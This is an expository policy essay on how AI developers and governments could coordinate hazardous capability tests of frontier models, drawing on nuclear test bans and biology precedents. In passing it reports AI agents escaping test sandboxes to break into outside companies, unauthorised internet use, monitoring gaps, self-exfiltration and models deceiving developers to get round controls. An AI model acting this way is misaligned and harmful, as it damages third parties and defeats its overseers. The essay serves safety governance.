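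The next agreement the three countries could reach depended heavily on which tests they could detect. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and the United States had discovered the first Soviet test that way in 1949. An underground test mostly produces seismic waves, and scientists at the time had trouble distinguishing a small explosion from an earthquake. The American government therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government suspected the inspections would be used for spying and offered no more than three.

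In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no debris crossed a border. The three countries went on testing underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. But it greatly reduced other people's exposure to fallout. France and China did not sign, and they continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

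A ban on all nuclear tests became more plausible as seismology improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not come into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Any one of them can therefore block the ban. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the ratifications were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents doubted that its monitoring network would catch very small tests and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing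 them.

American laboratories had already turned to substitutes for nuclear tests, such as computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. These substitutes made a ban easier for the United States to accept but less attractive to India, which objected that established nuclear powers could use them to improve their weapons. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested in the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature. The United States and Russia had each learned a great deal from hundreds of tests, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would.

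### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so they could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

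The scientists thought that building a mirror cell would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards that goal and gave it up. The group proposed that nobody try to build one, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. They made an exception for individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and can't reproduce. Their warning was voluntary, but less than two years later the American policy of 2026 introduced a partial ban by excluding the creation of mirror organisms from funding.

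Holding back from creating mirror bacteria was unusually easy because nobody was close to succeeding or had a product to lose. AI developers could similarly rule out some kinds of test before any model makes them possible. But they could have less time to agree, because a model can gain a dangerous ability that its developer never planned, whereas creating a mirror bacterium would take a long, deliberate project.

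### How well do these cases fit AI?

People who find the comparison misleading usually point to money. Homeland Security Newswire accepts that Asilomar helped keep research from moving faster than knowledge of its risks, but describes AI as a gold rush. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before selling shares to the public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. No biologist in 1974 faced comparable financial pressure. The nuclear treaties show that fierce rivals can accept limits, but those rivals were governments, which could make their own weapons laboratories comply. An AI company that gives up a test has no authority over its competitors.

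More encouragingly, only a few companies can test an unreleased frontier model, probably fewer than the laboratories that could have done the experiments Berg wanted to stop. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a hazardous test on it.

Public funding gave governments leverage over biology research that they mostly lack over AI developers, who pay for their own tests. Experience with bird flu research suggests that a rule tied to grants would miss most tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities. Governments would need other powers, which a later section discusses.

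AI tests are also hard for outsiders to detect. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and biologists usually want to publish, so their colleagues eventually find out what they did. A company can run a capability test in its own data centre without telling anyone. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face noticed it. A promise to test only in sealed sandboxes would, like the 1963 treaty, protect outsiders while letting developers go on learning. But the treaty worked partly because each side could check the other from a distance, and nobody can check a sandbox's connections that way.

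The pace of AI development makes the biologists' approach even harder to copy. The bird flu pause lasted a year and the American funding pause more than three. The highest estimate given earlier of America's lead over China in AI is also a year. Developers could pause one kind of test and keep building models, but a rating based on that test could then be several models out of date. Developers would have to agree on conditions for resuming much faster than the flu researchers and their governments did.

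The biologists at Asilomar had to persuade each other with hypothetical dangers, while AI developers can point to real accidents, most of which started with containment that the developers could have checked. That should make it easier to agree on at least some precautions.

The comparison with bird flu also fits some AI tests better than others. Testing a model that has already been trained is more like studying a virus already in circulation, because the danger remains whether or not anyone looks. Training a model to be better at causing harm is closer to the ferret experiments, and Epstein's "No Blue Sky" principle is a sensible way to judge it. OpenAI's hazardous training of gpt-oss passes, because anyone could have done the same to the model after its release. It would be much harder to justify training a closed model to help with biological weapons in a way that outsiders couldn't copy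 without first stealing the model.

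## What could AI developers agree to do?

AI developers could start with much smaller promises than the biologists made. The weakest agreement would commit them only to telling each other what went wrong in their tests. The strongest would require several companies to stop work on similar models whenever one model failed a test, or bar them all from building models above an agreed level. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, a problem for governments covered in the next section.

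### Share accidents and results

A developer considering a hazardous test needs to know how likely an accident is, but its own record usually provides little evidence. Suppose five developers have each run ten similar tests without an accident. If the chance of an accident were 26 per cent per test, a developer would still have a one-in-20 chance of ten clean tests, so its own record can rule out only higher risks with 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the records gives 50 clean tests, which rule out any risk above 5.8 per cent with the same confidence. The test in the earlier example was worth running if the chance of an accident was below 6.2 per cent, so only the pooled record would justify it. This assumes that the tests are comparable and independent, which they may not be if the developers share a contractor.

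Sharing results can also save developers from taking the same risk twice, as long as one result holds for several models.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. But xAI, Elon Musk's company, was still not a member in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

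Members share this information privately, so outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works, but events in 2026 give some reason for doubt. In late May, OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. Anthropic did not begin searching its own records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face break-in. Either Anthropic had not heard about the earlier signs or they did not prompt it to check.

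This kind of agreement could weaken if developers fear that rivals and lawyers will use their accident reports against them. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators. The Forum could reduce this fear by removing company names before it passes reports on. It would also need to collect the number of runs without accidents, because a list of accidents alone doesn't show how often they happen.

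### Test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with things like drug synthesis and biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

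The exchange shows that competitors can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. But the developers mostly tested how the models behaved, not how much harm they could do, and the models were already on sale. Handing a rival an unreleased model with its safeguards off would take much more trust, because the rival would see the product early and could lose control of it.

In the earlier example, a second hazardous test was worth about 16, less than the expected loss of 20 from even a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Developers should therefore be much more willing to exchange harmless tests than hazardous ones. They could also inspect each other's sandboxes or review the records of a finished test, neither of which requires running the model again.

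Experts seem only mildly enthusiastic about rival developers checking each other. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey in which 51 experts rated the idea 0.7 on average, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from AI companies averaged 1.2 and academics 0.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Agree on conditions for hazardous tests

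Developers could also promise to run hazardous tests only under certain conditions, which would directly reduce the chance of an accident. In the earlier example, reducing that chance from 10 to 2 per cent turns the test's net loss of 38 into a net gain of 42.

Common conditions would also weaken the replacement argument. In the earlier example, a developer could avoid an expected loss of 150 by persuading a careless rival to cancel its test. If common conditions cut the rival's chance of an accident from 15 to 2 per cent, the expected loss avoided falls to 20, so the developer has much less reason to test first.

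Developers could start from the requirements Anthropic set for outside evaluators in August 2026. By default, a cyber test may have no outside connection except to the model, and the evaluator must check this before every test. The prompt must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's own incidents, a factual statement like this was false, which may have made Claude doubt that the systems it saw were real. The monitor must be told which actions the test allows, and it must track the model's reasoning as well as its actions and network traffic.

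These conditions cover every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too. They don't bind other developers, but contractors could spread them. Irregular ran tests for four developers, and a contractor that has built a safer environment for one client could use it for the others.

Government testers could also help. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. Its own incident gives it relevant experience, but also gives developers a reason to check its advice.

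Such an agreement should specify who checks each condition and when, because a developer could sincerely promise to test safely and still fail to do so. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, "third-party evaluations above all". It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

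### Give the riskiest tests to one tester

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body to test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks. TechCentral reports that developers would fund it, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day.

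A specialist could make hazardous tests safer. Suppose five developers each run a test with a 2 per cent chance of an accident that causes 1,000 units of damage. The total expected damage is 100 units. If a specialist with better containment ran all five tests and reduced the chance of an accident to 0.5 per cent per test, the expected damage would fall to 25 units. The specialist could also avoid duplicate tests, because it would know which questions it had already answered.

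But all the models would then depend on the same containment, as several developers' models did in Irregular's tests. If one flaw let all five out at once, the expected loss would still be 25, but the worst accident would be five times as large. A single tester would also be an attractive target for thieves, and Alaga and Schuett point out that auditors are unlikely to have the defences of a leading developer.

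The body could also make the same mistake about every model. If five developers use independent tests that each miss 10 per cent of dangers, all five will miss a shared danger only once in 100,000 cases. If they all use the same test design, they could all miss it as often as once in ten cases. It would therefore be better to send only the hazardous tests to a single body and let developers and other evaluators keep running the harmless ones.

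Hassabis's timetable is another weakness. The body would need the model much earlier to guard against theft and misuse inside the company, but that is when developers would be least willing to share it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since started planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

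Certification could be especially useful, because developers would find it harder to hire a lenient auditor. Incident reports in a common format would make pooled accident records more reliable. But the three companies had not explained how the body would enforce its standards. They modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, but brokers must belong to FINRA by law and a government agency supervises it. The companies first wanted federal oversight of their body too, but dropped the idea when a draft White House order failed to win enough support. Unless the law requires membership, a company that dislikes a ruling could leave.

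### Pause together when one model fails

Alaga and Schuett propose a stronger agreement, in which one model's failed test makes several developers pause. Astra is a useful case for seeing how this would work. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined the scheme before August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The five steps would have been roughly as follows:

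1. An auditor tests Astra for dangerous capabilities, and Astra fails.
2. OpenAI stops training and releasing Astra and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models it has already released and stops publishing related research.
3. Anthropic and Google learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. OpenAI contains Astra more tightly, finds out why it failed and adds protections, while the other companies strengthen their own where necessary.
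5. Each company resumes work when it meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one Astra failed.

OpenAI took some of these precautions alone, but the third step depends on its rivals and would have been the hardest. Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that Mythos 5 was harmless, because the model had broken into real companies, but could have argued that it was not "similar" to Astra. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by their design, size, training data or computing power, but leave the actual measure for others to work out. The most important similarity is having the same dangerous ability. To check for it directly, Anthropic and Google might each have to run the hazardous test that Astra failed.

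A coordinated pause could therefore increase the number of hazardous tests. If all three companies had to pass one before resuming, and each test had a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, the expected accident loss in the example would be 60. Members could avoid some of these tests by using substitute tests to decide which models are similar, and by accepting strong safeguards as grounds for resuming when a further test would be too risky.

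Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Whoever publishes the result | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
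| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing a stopgap, because public pressure can fade and developers may not publish bad results. AISI, for example, kept testing after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The public also can't object to decisions it doesn't know about, such as a confidential deal that gives one customer early access to a dangerous model.

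A contract would add penalties, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign one. Even if they did, a company could choose to pay the penalty and carry on. Expulsion from an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum might be a more realistic punishment, but it would work only if membership is worth a lot, and xAI has managed without being a member.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone. One critic doubts that a single auditor would last. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market, and developers could choose the auditor most willing to accept their own view of their models. Companies might also sue an auditor for profits lost during a pause, which would make auditors reluctant to call one. These are serious problems for a voluntary scheme, but members could reduce them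 by agreeing in advance on a list of acceptable auditors and giving up the right to sue over a pause called in good faith.

Pausing also makes a test worth less to the developer. In the earlier example, a developer that finds a danger adds safeguards at a cost of 100. Suppose a failed test also triggers a pause that costs it another 300. The value of the test then falls from 62 to 8, which is less than the expected loss of 20 from a 2 per cent chance of an accident. The developer would rather avoid the pause by adding the safeguards without testing. Or it might test too gently to find anything.

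Alaga and Schuett hope for the opposite effect, that developers will invest more in safety and share what they learn so that nobody's model fails. That could happen if an outsider runs the tests and developers can't refuse them. If developers choose their own tests, avoiding a bad result is probably easier than fixing the problem.

Other companies may also try to exploit a pause. A leading developer could trigger one to slow its rivals, and a trailing developer could do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their methods during the pause and then make a sudden leap when it ends. Alaga and Schuett thought concerns about China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason now looks weaker, since TechCentral describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek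 and Zhipu AI as closing in on the frontier.

### Set a common limit on new models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that their models should not cross until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity scores mentioned earlier, intending them as a first step towards a common limit.

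A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, its score is:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent would score 0.99, about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 50 per cent. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and thinks developers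 may not be testing for them yet.

The main advantage of this measure is safety, because the model only has to predict text. Nobody needs to give it tools, switch off its safeguards or tell it to attack anything. If developers kept to a common limit, they would also postpone the hazardous tests that only models beyond it would need. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder near those scores and models to become more aware of being tested, so these tests could be riskier and less reliable.

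But perplexity doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and it misses a lot of progress. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, makes the model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Zvi notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress between the two. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but some of those may be hazardous tests.

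Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is −104 for both. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.65, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second.

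Developers could correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need a common set of texts that no model had seen in training. OpenAI took its test data from its internal code, which it is unlikely to share with rivals. An outside body could keep a secret set of texts and run the measurement for everyone.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models and to check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman backed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Zvi, hopes that other companies will publish their scores. Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set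 AI Safety Limits*. The first reports named no other developer that had agreed.

OpenAI has since taken up the idea as a company. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the first limit should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. This would help with the problem that the prospect of failing a test makes developers reluctant to look for danger. A developer would have to show that it can monitor its models before going past the limit, so it would gain from better evidence.

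### How could developers check each other?

In the earlier example of two developers, each gains 10 by testing if the other holds back, and 30 if the other tests too. A penalty of more than 30 for testing would make holding back the better choice, whatever the other developer does. But a developer faces the penalty only if someone discovers the test. If members would discover one secret test in four, the penalty would have to be more than 120 to have the same effect.

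It is very hard to check whether developers are obeying a ban on testing. A test that goes well may leave no trace outside the company, and inspectors who find no evidence of one can't be sure they looked in the right place. A forbidden test can also look like ordinary security work. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. An inspector would have to distinguish this from a test of how well a model attacks computers, even though the model might do much the same thing in both.

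Even a company that wants to know what its models have done can miss something, as Anthropic did when it first searched its records. Rivals with less access would find it much harder to show that no forbidden test had taken place.

A duty to report accidents is easier to check because other people often know about them. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Irregular warned its clients in late July, but Google waited until September to disclose. If an agreement had required disclosure within a week, Irregular's warning would have been enough to show that Google was late. But a duty to report can't reveal accidents that nobody has noticed, and results are harder to check than accidents because there is usually no victim.

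Common testing conditions fall between these extremes. Members can inspect a sandbox before a test, try its connections and check that someone is watching the run. They can't easily tell whether the developer runs the same test elsewhere under worse conditions. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes and giving an outsider the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. These measures would make secret tests riskier for a company, since many employees may know about the tests.

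Members also need to know that the model a developer releases is the one that was tested, which was not the case when ARC tested GPT-4. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two models' weights, or ask both models the same secret questions and compare the patterns in their answers. But developers often update models after release, so a match on release day doesn't show that later versions are the same as the tested model.

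Outside evaluators could check much more if they worked inside a company with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. For example, METR and Redwood found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that would have been very hard to find from the company's public reports. But they had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their findings, so one-time access can't replace continued checking.

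For an agreement to work, these evaluators must also be free to tell the other members about a breach. Alaga and Schuett would write this permission into the evaluator's contract. The evaluator could report only whether the company had followed the rules, and keep the company's test scores confidential. Rivals would know whether they could trust the company without learning how close it was to overtaking them.

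## What can governments change?

Developers can leave a voluntary agreement whenever they dislike it, and their lawyers may advise them not to sign one. A government can make cooperation legally safer, test models itself, set rules for every developer, or agree on limits with other governments. Any of these could change whether a hazardous test is worth running, and some could increase the number of hazardous tests.

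### Would an agreement break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are automatically illegal, whatever the companies' reasons.

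A coordinated pause, in which several developers stop similar work after one model fails a test, looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on the design. If each developer decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract between the developers carries the most risk. An arrangement in which a shared auditor decides when developers pause is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

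The features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. Developers are more likely to keep a promise if they write it down, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating. But a prosecutor could use these steps to prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were.

Even in a case-by-case review, a court might not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites an association of engineers that banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a developer's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and triple damages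 if the company loses.

In the earlier example of two developers, each got 50 if both held back and 10 if both tested, so an agreement to hold back was worth 40 to each. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 20 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit claiming that the agreement caused damage of 80. With ordinary damages, the expected loss would be 16, so the agreement would still be worthwhile. With triple damages, it would be 48, so the developer would be better off without the agreement, even though it is probably legal.

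In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a limited antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without it. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said the three companies had already been doing so for several weeks and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

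Lehane and Felstead could both be right, because sharing safety information is legally very different from agreeing to pause. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that sharing incident reports, flaws in models and defensive techniques may resemble this. Discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of development is riskier. These distinctions suggest roughly the following for the agreements in the previous section:

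| Agreement | What it covers | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share accident reports and flaws | Technical information about failures | Low |
| Common conditions for hazardous tests | How developers test, but not what they sell | Fairly low, if smaller rivals can meet the conditions |
| One shared test | Joint research | Fairly low, but higher if the result decides who may release a model |
| A shared auditor who can call a pause | Each developer's output, indirectly | Substantial |
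| A contract to pause, or a common limit on new models | Each developer's output, directly | High |

An agreement to hold back from a hazardous test should also be fairly safe legally if the companies remain free to release their products. But agreements about research can be illegal too. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control technology, and the carmakers settled. AI developers would need to show that their agreement prevents accidents and doesn't just spare them the cost of finding dangers.

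The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. It guarantees case-by-case review and, if the companies notify the government of their venture, limits damages to the actual loss. In the example, the limit on damages would reduce the expected legal loss from 48 to 16 and make the agreement worthwhile again. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Act only partly protects agreements to slow AI development. A shared hazardous test seems to fit the Act better because it is joint research.

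Companies have little official guidance on what cooperation antitrust law allows. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new ones. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had issued no replacement by July. In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the department was considering an update to the cybersecurity guidance and that no frontier developer had asked him for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

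Developers are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of antitrust experts in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

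Developers could ask for such a letter about shared conditions for hazardous tests. A narrow request would be easier to approve than a general exemption, and it would cover the precautions most likely to have prevented the break-ins of 2026. The letter would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, so some legal risk would remain. Felstead's cleanest solution, which he doesn't expect soon, is a law requiring developers to stop at a specified level of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

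### When does a government tester reduce the risk?

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department test models that developers give them voluntarily. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before release, according to aicentral.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both government bodies access to its systems at several stages of development, including versions of its models with no safeguards. It also gave them internal documents and live scores from the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic particularly valued the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and how attackers operate.

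In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate voluntary framework for testing whether American frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed it by its deadline. Officials ask developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but they don't plan to publish the details of the framework. Semafor reports that safety advocates object to this secrecy because governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Semafor's commentator thinks the tests are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that it has reason to keep this private.

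Some secrecy is sensible, because people can misuse published test tasks and attacks. But the government could publish its containment rules without revealing either. It could say whether a model has internet access during a test, who watches the run and how quickly they can stop it. Without this information, the people an accident might harm can't tell whether the government's tests are safer than the developers' own.

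A government tester reduces the risk of an accident if it replaces a developer's hazardous test with a safer one, but may increase the risk if the developer runs its own test as well. In the earlier example, a second independent test was worth about 16. If the government's test has a 2 per cent chance of an accident, the expected loss is 20, so the government should run it as a second test only if the result has further benefits worth at least 4. The result might, for example, help hospitals or power companies prepare for an attack. If better containment reduces the chance of an accident to 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10, and the second test is worthwhile even without those benefits.

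A public body that doesn't sell the model has less reason to want it to pass, but the government also has to be able to act on what it finds. If the body can only advise, a developer may ignore its warning, and the test loses value just as it does when a developer ignores warnings from its own tests. Testing 30 days before release is also late. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect because the testers had access during development.

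Government testers have their own conflicts of interest. A ministry that learns how a model breaks into computers may want to use the method against other countries, and may then be slow to tell software makers about the flaws. AISI's runs with live internet access showed that a public body can also be careless. Someone outside the government's testing body should therefore inspect its sandbox too.

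Governments can avoid some duplication by working together. AISI and similar bodies belong to an international network whose members have run joint exercises since 2024. In the third exercise, in 2025, they tested AI agents for risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents in different languages and settings, not to decide whether a particular model was safe. If two countries trust the same method, one has less reason to repeat a hazardous test that the other has already run. But a government may be reluctant to rely on another country's result when its own security is at stake, especially if the method is secret.

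### What do the rules require?

The European Union has the strongest requirement to test. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, losing control of a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must try to draw out a model's full ability and usually must also bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

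American states leave more to developers. As Tam explains in *United States*, California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks and then do what they described, but they largely choose their own tests. New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance with its law.

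In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would set national rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, points out that the bill doesn't prescribe a single testing method, and that the government could take away a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Licensing would make it harder for developers to hire a lenient verifier, although verifiers would still compete for their business.

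A law that requires hazardous tests can do harm. In the earlier example, the test with a 10 per cent chance of an accident had an expected net loss of 38. A law that made developers run that test before releasing a model would cause that loss. A better law would let the developer either provide evidence that the model is safe or add the safeguards it would need if the model were dangerous. The developer could then choose the safeguards when they cost less than the test's expected damage.

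**How developers run tests.** These rules focus much more on what developers must find out and disclose than on how to contain a dangerous test. The European code is a partial exception, because its security measures include isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out of a company's systems. But a sandbox that prevents this may still let a model attack another company. The FRONTIER Act's effect on containment would depend largely on whether the verifiers examined the developer's sandboxes as well as its test results.

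Under the bill, the Commerce Department could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could stop an extremely dangerous test, but probably not one like those that led to the 2026 break-ins, which were serious but not catastrophic. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses earlier. American policy on gain-of-function research is already stricter, requiring funded scientists to stop immediately if their work unexpectedly appears to fall under the ban.

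**Reporting incidents.** The European code gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. As enacted, California's law covers losses of control that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, thefts of weights that lead to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it fit the last category. A law aimed at hazardous tests should cover any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems, even if nobody is hurt.

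Reporting deadlines also can't make up for slow detection. A developer that notices a break-in after 11 days and reports it within five more would leave the victim unaware for up to 16 days. A law would need to require live monitoring as well as reporting.

Penalties can make developers take account of the harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the accident loss saw a gain of 52 from a test that caused society an expected loss of 38. Suppose the government fines it 600 for each accident:

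| Chance of an accident | Developer's gain without a fine | Developer's gain with a fine of 600 | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | −8 | −38 |
| 2% | 60 | 48 | 42 |

(The fine is not part of society's net gain, because the money only changes hands.)

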